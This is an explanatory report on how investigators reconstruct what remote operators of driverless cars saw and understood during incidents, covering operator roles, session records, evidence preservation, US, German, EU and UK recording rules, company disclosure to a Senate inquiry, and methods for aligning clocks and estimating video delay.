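# Reconstructing what remote human operators of autonomous vehicles knew during incidents

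## What remote operators do and what it means to say that one knew something

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks have remote operators in control rooms, often in another state and sometimes on another continent, who look through a vehicle's cameras and help its software when it cannot determine what to do. When one of these vehicles crashes or breaks a traffic law, investigators often want to know what the operator knew at the time. This is hard to find out because the operator saw the street only through a screen, may have dealt with the vehicle for only a few seconds, and may remember nothing about it by the time anyone asks.

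In a typical contact, a driverless car has stopped in a city street and its software sends a question to a control room. A person there reads the question, looks at the video and picks an answer, and the car moves off. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an early statement of facts from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such exchange in Austin in January 2026. A person in Michigan answered "No" when asked whether a school bus had its signals on, and the car drove past the bus.

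In this report, a remote operator is any person outside the vehicle who watches, advises or drives it over a data link. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver.

### Watching, advising and driving

The industry has no standard terms for this work. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote operators to seven companies. The replies from Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox are probably the most detailed public account of the job in the companies' own words. Zoox calls its operators "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional said that it does not use remote assistance operators, but it described agents who approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path.

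Most definitions of remote operation are based on SAE J3016, the industry standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard's two terms. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere supplies information when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does all the driving, and the person does not have to answer in real time. In remote driving, a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time.

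*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's system. An ADS senses its surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The paper describes an operator who turns a steering wheel to indicate that the car should go around an object, while the software treats the movement as a hint about the object and does the steering itself. An investigator who has only a photograph of the control room, or a video of the operator's hands, therefore cannot tell whether the operator was assisting or driving.

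Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of both kinds of work, arguing that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for. The companies use the word loosely. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. Zoox says that its control room monitors the fleet, but that its tacticians stay out of the loop until a request arrives. Waymo says that its agents do not continuously monitor vehicles, which fits its staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. "Was anyone watching the car?" is therefore too vague a question to put to a company, since a yes could mean only that somebody had the car as a dot on a map.

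In these letters, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all say that their operators cannot drive the vehicles remotely. Tesla says that its operators can take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then caps the speed at 10 mph. They can also "nudge" a car a short distance forward or back. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

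Some critics reject the distinction between advising and driving. Waymo has described an operator's answer as just one additional input to the software. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one computer input among many for decades, and that supplying one input can be enough to make someone a driver. The comparison is weaker where the software really does check the answer and can refuse it, as all the companies say theirs does. But Shi and colleagues concede that an operator who tells the ADS that an area is drivable may lead it to disregard an object it had already detected there. For a reconstruction, then, the label "advice" does not settle how much the advice mattered. (It may matter a good deal for the operator's legal duties, which are a separate subject.)

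Operators also work after a crash. At Waymo, a US-based Event Response Team deals with police and passengers, arranges towing and collects data for the reports that regulators require. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent called 911 after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, and later gave the car directions to move to the curb. People in this role learn about incidents by telephone as well as by video, and they produce some of the records that others later rely on.

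### A session, and who can move the vehicle

A session is one period of contact between a vehicle and a remote operator, from the request or alert to disconnection. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) presents a diagram of the states a vehicle passes through, developed with the help of people who build and run teleoperation systems. The diagram is a proposal that nobody had yet tested on the road, and the companies depart from it in important ways.

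Before the session, the ADS drives alone, and only it can make the vehicle move. A fleet manager may be monitoring many vehicles at once and could in principle order a stop, but Wolf and colleagues doubt that someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about any one vehicle to do so.

A session starts when the ADS requests help or when the fleet manager notices something unusual and calls in an operator. At Tesla, a passenger can also start one. A crash can start one too. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach an operator in about a tenth of a second, and designed the car to pull over whether or not the operator confirms the collision. Often the vehicle has by then already stopped itself somewhere relatively safe, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

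The vehicle then waits while software finds a free operator and the operator takes in the scene. In Wolf and colleagues' model, a vehicle that has stopped in a minimal risk condition stays put until the operator releases it. But Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo's letter adds that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. In such a system, a car may move after sending a request without having received an answer, so an investigator needs records of both the answer and its arrival.

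Depending on the company, the operator then answers a question, approves a plan, draws a path or (in Wolf and colleagues' model) switches the ADS off. In remote assistance, the ADS still turns the operator's input into movement, and the companies say it can reject the input or delay acting on it. Waymo points to a video in which a car holds off taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. In remote driving, the operator moves the vehicle within any limits the software enforces. Tesla's software lets remote driving begin only from a standstill and requires a connection check.

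Once the vehicle is under way, the operator may keep watching, and in the diagram can still trigger a stop. But the operator can also leave at any moment. A Waymo agent returns to a general pool after an interaction that typically lasts seconds. Shi and colleagues consider continued monitoring mandatory only where the advice has taken the vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. An operator can therefore give an answer, disconnect, and never see what the car did in response.

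After disconnection, the ADS alone controls the vehicle unless someone at the scene takes over. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an emergency in which a police officer climbed into a Waymo car and, with the company on the line, needed nearly a minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage.

### Sent, shown, noticed, understood

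"The operator knew" can mean at least four things, and disputes about these incidents tend to slide between them.

*Sent* means that the vehicle transmitted data containing the fact to that operator's workstation. *Shown* means that the workstation displayed it, large enough and for long enough that a person could see it. *Noticed* means that the operator picked it out. *Understood* means that the operator grasped what it meant for the decision at hand. The terms follow the path of the information as Shi and colleagues trace it, and information can be lost at every step. The vehicle encodes its sensor data to fit the network, software at the workstation decodes the data and may alter it, a monitor displays the result, and the remaining steps depend on the operator's attention, perception and judgment.

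An invented case makes the gaps easier to see. A driverless car has stopped at dusk behind a delivery truck in a narrow street. Its software sends an operator a request to pass on the left. A man is kneeling by the truck's left rear wheel to free a strap. The operator approves the request, and the car pulls out and hits him. The car's stored recording from a camera on its left side shows him clearly for six seconds.

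Suppose first that the car transmitted only the forward view, in which the truck hides the man. The company holds the fact in the sense that it is stored on a disk in the car. An engineer who opens the file the next morning will see the man, but the operator could not have. In a second case, a network log proves that the car transmitted the side view, but the workstation never displayed it because a map covered that pane on the operator's screen. In a third, the pane was visible, and a screen recording shows the man for two seconds, about the size of a thumbnail. The recording cannot show whether the operator was looking at him or reading the question. In a fourth, the operator did look and remembers the shape by the wheel, but took it for a sack.

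In all these versions, the session log records the same question, the same "yes" and the same two times, so a wrong answer alone does not show where the information was lost. An answer that mentions a specific detail is better evidence. If the operator had typed "wait for the man by the wheel", she must have noticed him. Unless somebody had telephoned her, the car must also have sent data showing him, and the screen must have displayed him. An answer that is merely correct proves much less, since a cautious operator might say no to every truck at dusk.

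Operators often receive less information than the company holds, by design. Motional gives its agents the exterior cameras and sensors but no cabin video or sound, so a company recording could contain a passenger's shouted warning that could not have reached the agent. Information also arrives late. Motional told Markey's staff that it took about 300 milliseconds to travel from vehicle to operator, and Zoox acknowledges in its letter that what an operator sees or hears may be out of date. A claim about what an operator knew therefore needs to specify a time. "She could see the man" may be true when the car struck him but false when she answered.

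### Who reconstructs, and why

Several kinds of investigator may examine the same few seconds of an incident, and they differ in what evidence they can obtain and what they are trying to decide.

The NTSB looks for a probable cause and issues safety recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or recall a car. In the Austin case it made Waymo and the school district parties to the investigation, which gives it access to company records and expertise but leaves it relying partly on the company whose conduct is in question. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the start of the investigation. The NTSB usually looks well beyond the individual's conduct. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the operating procedures and the way the test was designed and approved among the issues it examined in an earlier case involving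 an automated shuttle. In the case of the kneeling man, it would want to know why anyone built a session in which an operator could say yes without the side view. It can also make missing evidence a finding. In a March 2026 report on crashes of partly automated cars, the NTSB (2026) named the lack of federal requirements for data recording as a safety issue.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects across a fleet and can force a recall. When NHTSA (2025) opened its evaluation of Waymo cars near school buses, it started from one incident and argued that earlier ones were likely, given the miles the fleet had driven. Waymo then recalled the software, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency has since opened a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked. What an operator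 knew matters to that question because updating the software that recognizes buses may not prevent the next case if a person's wrong answer led the car to pass the bus.

State regulators grant and withdraw permits, so they ask whether a company kept to its permit and reported honestly. According to Nuro's letter, California's Department of Motor Vehicles also reviews the company's California-based operators and adds them to the relevant permits. Police want to know whether somebody broke the law and whom they can cite. They reach the scene first, but the operator's screen is elsewhere, so to learn what it showed they depend on what the company volunteers or what they can get with a warrant.

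A company may also hire a law firm to investigate, which then hires engineers, as Cruise did after its San Francisco crash in October 2023. These investigators can read internal messages and interview employees within weeks, which few outsiders ever get to do. But the company pays for the work and defines its scope, and if it is worried about its permits, it may care more about what managers told regulators than about what an operator saw. Courts consider only the claims the parties bring and the evidence they obtain from each other, and the question in court easily shifts from what an operator knew to what she should have known.

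Academics, journalists and legislators mostly work from published material. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey put the same questions to seven companies, which allowed it to compare their delays and licensing rules. But every company refused to disclose how often its operators intervene, and Waymo withheld incident-level logs as confidential. On the Austin incident, the office could only ask whether the operator held a US driver's license, which bears on what the operator was likely to understand about school buses, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Only the session's records can establish what was on the screen when the operator answered "No".

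## Which records exist and how investigators get them

Most of the evidence about a session belongs to the company that ran it, and some of it may not outlast the session. There is no standard list of what a remote-operation system records. The closest substitute is the set of answers to the Senate inquiry of February 2026, in which Markey (2026) asked seven companies how they log, audit and review their operators' involvement, particularly in crashes. The answers differ a good deal. Zoox logs what its operators enter, May Mobility also records their screens, and Nuro says little more than that it keeps detailed logs and reviews them.

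The table lists the main kinds of record. Its third column shows which of the four levels (sent, shown, noticed, understood) each kind can provide evidence for.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can support | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | Company | That a session took place, when, and under whose account | Retention limits |
| Question and reply | Company; sometimes also the vehicle's log | *Shown*, for the question itself; *noticed* or *understood* if the reply mentions a detail | Codes that nobody can read after a software change |
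| Transmitted video | Company, if it keeps any | *Sent* | Deletion when the session ends |
| Screen recording | Company, if it makes one | *Shown* | Deletion after its use in training |
| Onboard recording | Vehicle, then company | The most that the vehicle could have sent | Overwriting; crash damage |
| Network log | Company; mobile carrier | *Sent*, with times | Short retention |
| Clicks and camera choices | Company | *Shown*; sometimes *noticed* | Software that never logs them |
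| Voice and chat | Company; emergency services | *Noticed* and *understood* | Unrecorded calls; deleted messages |
| Shift and workload records | Company or staffing contractor | How likely the operator was to notice something | Layoffs; a change of contractor |
| Training material | Company or staffing contractor | What the operator had learned, which bears on *understood* | New versions that replace the old |
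| Bus cameras, street cameras, emergency-call logs | Schools, shops, cities, emergency services | What was there to see, and when | Overwriting, sometimes within days |

### What each record can prove

Investigators usually start with the session log, since every company keeps one in some form. Aurora starts recording when an operator opens the software and links the recording to that operator's user ID. May Mobility copies its operators' proposals into the vehicle's log, which gives investigators two records to compare. These logs can show who answered and when, but not what the operator saw.

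Investigators should examine the car's question and the operator's reply separately. For the question, they should get the exact words on the screen, the answers offered and any answer the software had already highlighted. A log may record the reply only as a code such as "response 2", whose meaning may depend on the software version running that day. Investigators should also find out what happened to the reply, because a Waymo car may have resolved the question itself before the reply arrived.

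Video causes the most confusion, because an onboard recording, the transmitted video and a recording of the operator's screen can all show the same scene. The onboard recording is usually the sharpest, and a company that wants to show outsiders what happened will probably use it. But it establishes only the most the vehicle could have sent the operator.

May Mobility does not keep the raw data stream after a session ends, but it records its operators' screens during their shifts, for training and to improve its operations. The screen recording is probably more useful for a reconstruction, since it can capture the layout of the display and anything that covered part of it. Aurora says that it records sessions, but not whether the recordings include the images. Motional, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox describe logs of interactions, actions or inputs, but none of them says in its letter whether it keeps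 the transmitted video or a copy of the screen, so an investigator has to ask. Waymo trains its agents on playback of real recorded events, which suggests that it keeps enough data to replay at least some scenes. If a company keeps neither the video nor a copy of the screen, investigators have only the onboard recording and whatever engineers can work out about how the system degraded it on the way to the operator.

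Among automatic records, clicks and camera choices are usually the best evidence of an operator's attention. If the operator enlarged the left camera's view two seconds before answering, she was probably looking at it. Companies say that they log "actions" or "inputs", but those words may cover only what an operator sends to the vehicle. A developer may have seen no reason to log enlarging a picture or dragging a map aside, since neither changes anything in the vehicle. Tesla also says that its internal software can detect inattentive or distracted operators. It does not explain how, but a timestamped alert would be very useful to investigators.

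A network log records when data left the vehicle, when it reached the workstation and how much was lost in between. If the log shows that nothing arrived for two seconds, the operator cannot have been watching live video then, whatever the onboard recording contains.

Operators reveal what they have understood when they talk to other people. Tesla's operators can speak with passengers, and a public agency may hold a recording of the 911 call Waymo's agent made after the Santa Monica crash. That call is evidence of what the agent understood by then, which may be more than they understood at the moment of impact. Other conversations leave no record. Motional's supervisors work on site with the agents, so an agent who wants a second opinion can presumably ask for one in person.

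Shift and workload records help an investigator judge how likely it is that an operator saw something, but they cannot prove it. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work a little under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and fill in a questionnaire about rest and sobriety before starting. Zoox monitors its operators' workload in real time. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines for vendor companies, so some of their personnel files may be held by an employer that no US agency has ever written to.

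Training files help with the last of the four levels, since an operator may see a flashing light and not know what the law requires. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, so an investigator can ask whether the agent was certified for that type and what the training covered on a topic such as school buses. Until recently, outsiders had little to compare such files with. In August 2026, AVSC (2026), an industry consortium linked to the standards body SAE, published a best practice on training remote assistance operators. It covers baseline topics, tests after training, retraining and interface design. The guidance is voluntary, and it came out seven months after the Austin school bus incident, too late to serve as a benchmark for the operator in that case.

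Companies create more records when they investigate an operator's mistake. May Mobility builds a simulation of the event and counsels the operator, while Waymo immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining. Notes from those conversations may contain the operator's earliest explanation, but the operator may have said what they thought a supervisor wanted to hear. The simulation is an interpretation of the evidence.

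Layoffs can make all of these records less useful even when nobody deletes a file. The company still has its databases, but the operators and the people who knew what the fields meant are gone.

Outside recordings matter most when there was no collision. NHTSA opened its evaluation of Waymo and school buses after a media report of one incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A camera on a bus or shop front can show what was visible at the scene, with an angle and a clock that the company did not set, but it cannot show what reached the operator.

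### What to secure first

On the first day, an investigator should send every likely holder of records a preservation letter telling them to stop deleting evidence. The letter costs almost nothing and can cover every record in the table. The collection order here is a judgment about which records usually disappear soonest, because most companies do not publish their retention periods. May Mobility, for example, says only that it permanently deletes logs and data when those periods end.

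In the first hours, investigators should collect footage from outside cameras, whose owners may overwrite it without knowing that it matters, and the onboard recording, especially if the car is about to return to service. They should also collect any transmitted video still in temporary storage and get the operator's account, which is most useful if given before the operator has watched the onboard recording.

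The investigator should secure screen recordings, network logs, voice recordings and chat next, within days. The investigator should also have the company preserve a working copy of the workstation software, because an update to the interface may make it difficult to display an old session as the operator saw it.

Investigators can usually wait a little longer to request session logs, click logs, emergency-call recordings and access logs. Access logs show who opened a file after the incident, and they became evidence in the Cruise investigation. Schedules, training material and company policies tend to last longest. Investigators still need to know the date of each version, because a company may send a training manual that it rewrote after the crash.

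Below is an example of a request to the company about a single incident. It covers the whole session because an operator may have given the decisive answer well before the collision.

1. All data that the vehicle sent to the operator's workstation, from one minute before the request for help until one minute after disconnection, in the original encoding.
2. Any recording of the operator's screen or workstation for the same period, with sound.
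3. The onboard recording from every camera and sensor for the same period and through the end of the incident.
4. Network logs from both ends of the connection, including delays, lost data and changes in picture quality.
5. A log of everything the operator did at the workstation, including camera choices, zooming and the movement of windows, with a working copy of the software version in use.
6. The session log in its original format, with the question as it appeared on the screen, the available answers, the reply, the time the reply reached the vehicle and whether the ADS used it.
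7. Calls and messages between the operator and supervisors, colleagues, passengers, police or emergency services.
8. The operator's shift that day, including breaks, other sessions, waiting requests and any alert about fatigue or distraction.
9. The operator's training and certification records, and the training material and instructions in force on that date.
10. Every internal review, ticket or simulation of the incident, including drafts.
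11. Logs showing who has opened, copied, changed or deleted any of these records.
12. For each record that the company cannot supply, whether it ever existed, when it disappeared, and under what rule or on whose decision.

The last item is there because "we have no such record" can mean either that the system never made one or that someone deleted it after the crash.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo for

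NHTSA's information request to Waymo, dated December 3, 2025, is a useful real example to compare with this list. The agency gave Waymo until January 20, 2026 to reply. A company that fails to answer fully and on time faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Five of the items concern remote operators. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including the criteria the ADS or an operator uses to decide that the car may proceed. The answer could show what an operator was supposed to understand about a bus with its lights flashing. The agency also asked how Waymo designs and changes the operators' interface, which would help establish which version an operator was using.

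Two items deal with the timing of sessions. For cars with a human supervisor on board, NHTSA asked for the precise time the supervisor requested remote help and the full extent of the interaction that followed. For cars without one, it asked only for the time the system requested help. This gap is strange because a driverless car has no supervisor to interview, so the exchange between software and operator matters more. Waymo could have answered the driverless item completely without disclosing when the operator replied or what the reply was.

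The fifth item may fill some of the gap. It demands all video of remote assistance involvement in an incident, even if the operator was only monitoring. But NHTSA did not define such video, which could be the onboard recording for the period of the session, the transmitted video, or a recording of the operator's screen. Each is evidence of something different. For the minimum period the video must cover, the item refers to requests 6a and 6b, which are about file numbers and how Waymo learned of an incident. The agency almost certainly meant 8a and 8b, which call for video starting at least 30 seconds before a collision or a suspected violation. If a session began earlier, part of it would fall outside that minimum, though the words "all video" should still cover it.

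NHTSA did not specifically ask for network logs, clicks, camera choices, screen layout, or the operator's shifts and training. It defined "document" broadly, to include work schedules, manuals, and data processing inputs and outputs, and "Waymo" to include contractors, but these definitions apply only where a request uses those words. To get the network log of one session, NHTSA would have to argue that the log was related to a complaint, to one of Waymo's own analyses, or to a safety measure, and a company lawyer could reasonably argue that it was not.

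The omissions make sense because the agency was looking for a defect across a fleet. An investigator of a single session could still borrow several of the letter's requirements. Waymo had to state the source of each answer and the date it last gathered the information. It also had to supply its internal analyses, even those in draft. If it withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to list the document's date, subject, author and recipients, so NHTSA would at least know the document existed.

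The agency also asked for a composite video of each incident, with the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users drawn in and synchronized. The video would be very helpful for understanding the software but misleading as evidence of what the operator knew, because Waymo would have made it for NHTSA after the event.

### What the law requires companies to record, keep or report

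Legislators have mostly written recording rules to cover the vehicle. Some rules also cover the remote operator, usually by requiring a record of messages to and from the vehicle.

The main federal rule in the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report crashes. It has been in force since June 16, 2025, and covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, set off an air bag or led to a vehicle being towed. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in some circumstances even if it does not. If a company learns something materially new about a crash it had to report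 within five days, it must update the report the following month.

The order does not specify what companies must record or how long they must keep it. A company that lacks some of the information by the deadline must send what it has and explain the gap. If a driverless car hits a child, the company must report it within five days. The order does not cover incidents without a crash, so a company does not have to report a driverless car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything.

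These reports contain little information about the remote operator. The form's field for the type of driver or operator includes a remote option, but it does not clearly distinguish remote driving from remote advising. IIHS, a safety research institute funded by US auto insurers, has asked NHTSA to separate the two in that field and define them carefully. Until NHTSA does, a reader of the data can tell what part the operator played only if the company explained it in the written narrative.

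California's Vehicle Code has a recording requirement, but it applies only to the vehicle. A 2012 provision requires an autonomous vehicle to have a separate mechanism that stores its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be protected from overwriting and kept for three years. The provision covers only part of the onboard recording and does not mention what the vehicle transmitted. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles covers remote operators in its regulations, mainly through rules on their qualifications. Zoox says its operator training follows one of those rules. The department proposed a broad revision of the regulations in April 2025, so an investigator should check which version was in force on the day of the incident.

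German law goes further. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under "technical supervision", meaning a person who can remotely deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers it proposes. Section 1g of the act requires the vehicle's keeper to store specified data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and also in accidents and near-accidents. The data include the times at which the supervisor approved alternative maneuvers, commands and information the vehicle received from outside, and connection data such as delay and bandwidth. These cover much of a session log and part of a network log. The required data do not include the images on the supervisor's screen, so they can help show what the supervisor did and how good the connection was, but not what the supervisor saw.

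The two established recording rules in the United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries adopt, cover only the vehicle. One requires an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The other, in the regulation on automated lane keeping, requires a log of when the system switched on or off and when it prompted the person in the driver's seat to take over. The European Union made event data recorders mandatory in new cars in stages from 2022. Its 2022 regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles goes a little further by requiring the vehicle to record the ADS's requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs, but not the images the operator saw.

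The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators, companies that will be responsible for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. It allows the government to require them to collect and share information, makes it an offense to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. These provisions could cover the control room as well as the vehicle, but the details depend on secondary regulations, and the government does not aim to have the whole system working until the second half of 2027.

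### What companies withhold, and why

Companies are not legally required to answer a senator's letter, so their replies to Markey show how much they will disclose voluntarily. The letter asked each company 14 questions, with 11 on how remote assistance works and one each on past incidents, on training and monitoring, and on internal policies. It requested answers by February 17, 2026. Aurora and Waymo replied that day, four others on March 3, and Tesla on March 26.

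For anyone reconstructing an incident, the companies' answers to Senator Edward J. Markey about past incidents and internal policies matter more than their silence on how often operators intervene, which his office listed first among its findings. Markey had asked for every recorded crash, near-miss or disengagement in which remote assistance played a part, with the date, the place and the lessons learned. Waymo and May Mobility refused to provide this information or their internal policies, calling both confidential. Tesla answered neither question in its letter. Aurora answered the question on incidents by repeating that its operators do not drive the trucks, which is beside the point because Markey had also asked about advice. Only Motional gave a direct answer, saying that it had never had a crash or near-miss in which remote assistance was a cause or a contributing factor.

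The companies' main argument is commercial. Waymo says that the rate of requests would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors, and that disclosing its procedures and technical limits could also harm national security. May Mobility adds that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro mentions security and privacy. Some of this is plausible. A full description of how operators connect to vehicles would help an attacker, and a falling rate of requests is some evidence that the software has improved. The argument is much weaker when an investigator wants to know what one operator received and answered during a past incident.

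It is also an argument against publication more than against private disclosure. Waymo objected to putting such details in a letter that others might publish "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered a private briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways of answering. NHTSA's procedure provides the protection that Waymo says is missing, because the company submits a full version for the agency and a redacted one for the public, with reasons for each redaction. The agency can therefore hold the complete session log while journalists, researchers and the injured person's family see only the redacted version.

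Similarly, the standing order lets a company claim confidentiality for only three fields in a crash report: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. The first two may matter little to a reconstruction, but the narrative is where a company would explain that a remote operator was involved. NHTSA says that companies should limit these claims to specific protectable information, and that claims may not succeed. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they do not seek confidentiality for their narratives.

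Tesla redacted its crash narratives until May 2026. When unredacted narratives appeared in the public data, reporters found at least two robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator had been driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The earlier crash happened in July 2025, so for about ten months the public could know that it had occurred but could not learn from its narrative that a remote operator had been steering.

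The change may not apply to all of Tesla's reports. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla still regularly redacted details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. They argued that NHTSA can reject such confidentiality claims but apparently does not do so with Tesla. Both accounts can be true if Tesla stopped redacting its robotaxi narratives but kept redacting the others, though the senators do not discuss the robotaxi reports separately.

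The two senators also want the standing order to cover incidents without a crash, including traffic violations and encounters with school buses. That would give investigators an official starting point for cases like Austin, where they now depend on a bus camera or a news report. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on remote operators with its own reporting requirements. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on July 30, 2026, NHTSA began its first update of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017 and opened a public docket whose topics include remote assistance and what companies should do after a crash.

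## Working out what was on the operator's screen, and when

Even when a company hands over all its records, the times in them rarely agree. The vehicle, the company's server, the operator's workstation and any shop camera across the street each have their own clock. A half-second difference between two clocks can reverse the apparent order of events. For example, an operator may seem to have answered after a school bus put out its stop arm when she actually answered before. Investigators therefore convert the records to one clock, work out how late the video reached the operator's screen, and then reconstruct what the screen showed.

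### Putting the records on one clock

Before converting any timestamps, an investigator should find out what each one marks. The timestamp on a reply may mark when the operator clicked, when the workstation sent the message, when the server received it or when a database stored it. The timestamp on a video frame may mark when the camera captured it or when another computer wrote it to disk, perhaps a second later. The people who wrote the software can usually settle this in one conversation, which is safer than guessing from a column heading.

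Time zones cause larger errors, but these are easier to spot. When it is 7:00 on a January morning in Austin, it is 8:00 for Waymo's agents in Michigan and 21:00 for those in the Philippines. An evening session in Austin falls on the next calendar day in the Philippines, so searching shift records by date can turn up the wrong person. Investigators usually convert every time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and keep the original beside it. Some systems log raw GPS time, which is 18 seconds ahead of UTC because it ignores leap seconds. The investigator should state the chosen time standard once and use it throughout. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, an extract from the NTSB's factual report on a drone crash in Arizona, gives every time in mountain standard time and notes this beside the first one.

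Investigators still have to find the offset, the amount by which one clock is ahead of another. They look for events that appear in two records. Messages between machines are best, because the sender and the receiver each log them. Suppose a vehicle sends the server a message at 5.00 s on the vehicle's clock, and the server logs its arrival at 4.70 s on the server's clock. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so the vehicle's clock must be at least 0.30 s ahead. The server replies at 4.72 s, and the vehicle logs the reply at 5.22 s. If the vehicle's clock were more than 0.50 s ahead, the reply would have arrived before the server sent it. The vehicle's clock is therefore between 0.30 and 0.50 s ahead, or 0.4 ± 0.1 s.

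In general, let t1 be the time the vehicle sends its message, t2 the time the server receives it, t3 the time the server answers and t4 the time the vehicle receives the answer, each on the clock of the machine concerned. Then:

- vehicle's lead over the server = [(t1 − t2) + (t4 − t3)] / 2
- largest possible error = [(t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)] / 2

The margin of error is half the total time the two messages spent traveling. The midpoint is exactly right only if both trips took equally long. Motional's delay, for example, is 300 milliseconds (ms) from vehicle to operator but only 80 ms in the other direction, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If its timing messages had the same delays, the midpoint would be off by 110 ms. The true value would still lie inside the interval, which is a good reason to keep the interval and not just the midpoint.

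Cameras that belong to outsiders exchange no messages with the vehicle, so the investigator has to match their footage to the vehicle's log using a physical event that both recorded. For example, a shop camera may show the car's hazard lights coming on, and the car's log should contain the command that switched them on. If the camera records five frames a second, it can place that moment only to within 0.2 s. The investigator also has to be sure that the two records describe the same event. A thud on the cabin microphone, a spike in the accelerometer data and a software message reporting a collision may come from three different moments of one crash.

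Clocks also drift, meaning they steadily gain or lose time. An ordinary quartz clock may drift by a second or two a day. Over a one-minute session that is about a thousandth of a second, too little to matter, but a shop camera that nobody has set for a month may be off by most of a minute. To measure the drift, an investigator can film the camera's time display beside a phone showing network time, then repeat this later. If the camera is 42.0 s slow on the day after the incident and 43.4 s slow a week after that, it is losing 0.2 s a day and was about 41.8 s slow at the time of the incident. The estimate is unreliable if somebody reset the clock in between or the machine corrected itself, so logs of clock corrections are worth requesting too.

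Good equipment makes most of this unnecessary. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, fitted GPS receivers to two small computers, one for a remotely driven car and one for its control station. The clocks agreed to within about 3 millionths of a second on average and 12 at worst. An earlier version of the system took its time from a network server and was usually within 0.4 ms, but could be 4 ms out. Either would be ample for judging what an operator saw. When the uncertainty in a real case is a tenth of a second or more, the cause is more likely to be missing logs than any limit of the technology. (GPS timing does need a clear signal, which a car in a parking garage may not have.)

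### How late the picture was

Once the capture time of a frame is on the common clock, the relation is simple:

time on screen = capture time on the common clock + video delay

The video delay is the sum of the time spent encoding the picture in the vehicle, sending it over the network, decoding it at the workstation and displaying it. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) divides the network part further, into the radio link, the mobile carrier's transport network and its core network. If the control center is outside the carrier's own network, an internet connection adds delay and makes it less predictable. The paper calculates these transit times from the number of nodes, the load and the capacity of the links, so its results can't replace measurements from a particular session. But the breakdown helps in deciding whom to ask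 for evidence, since the carrier holds it for some parts of the delay and the company for others.

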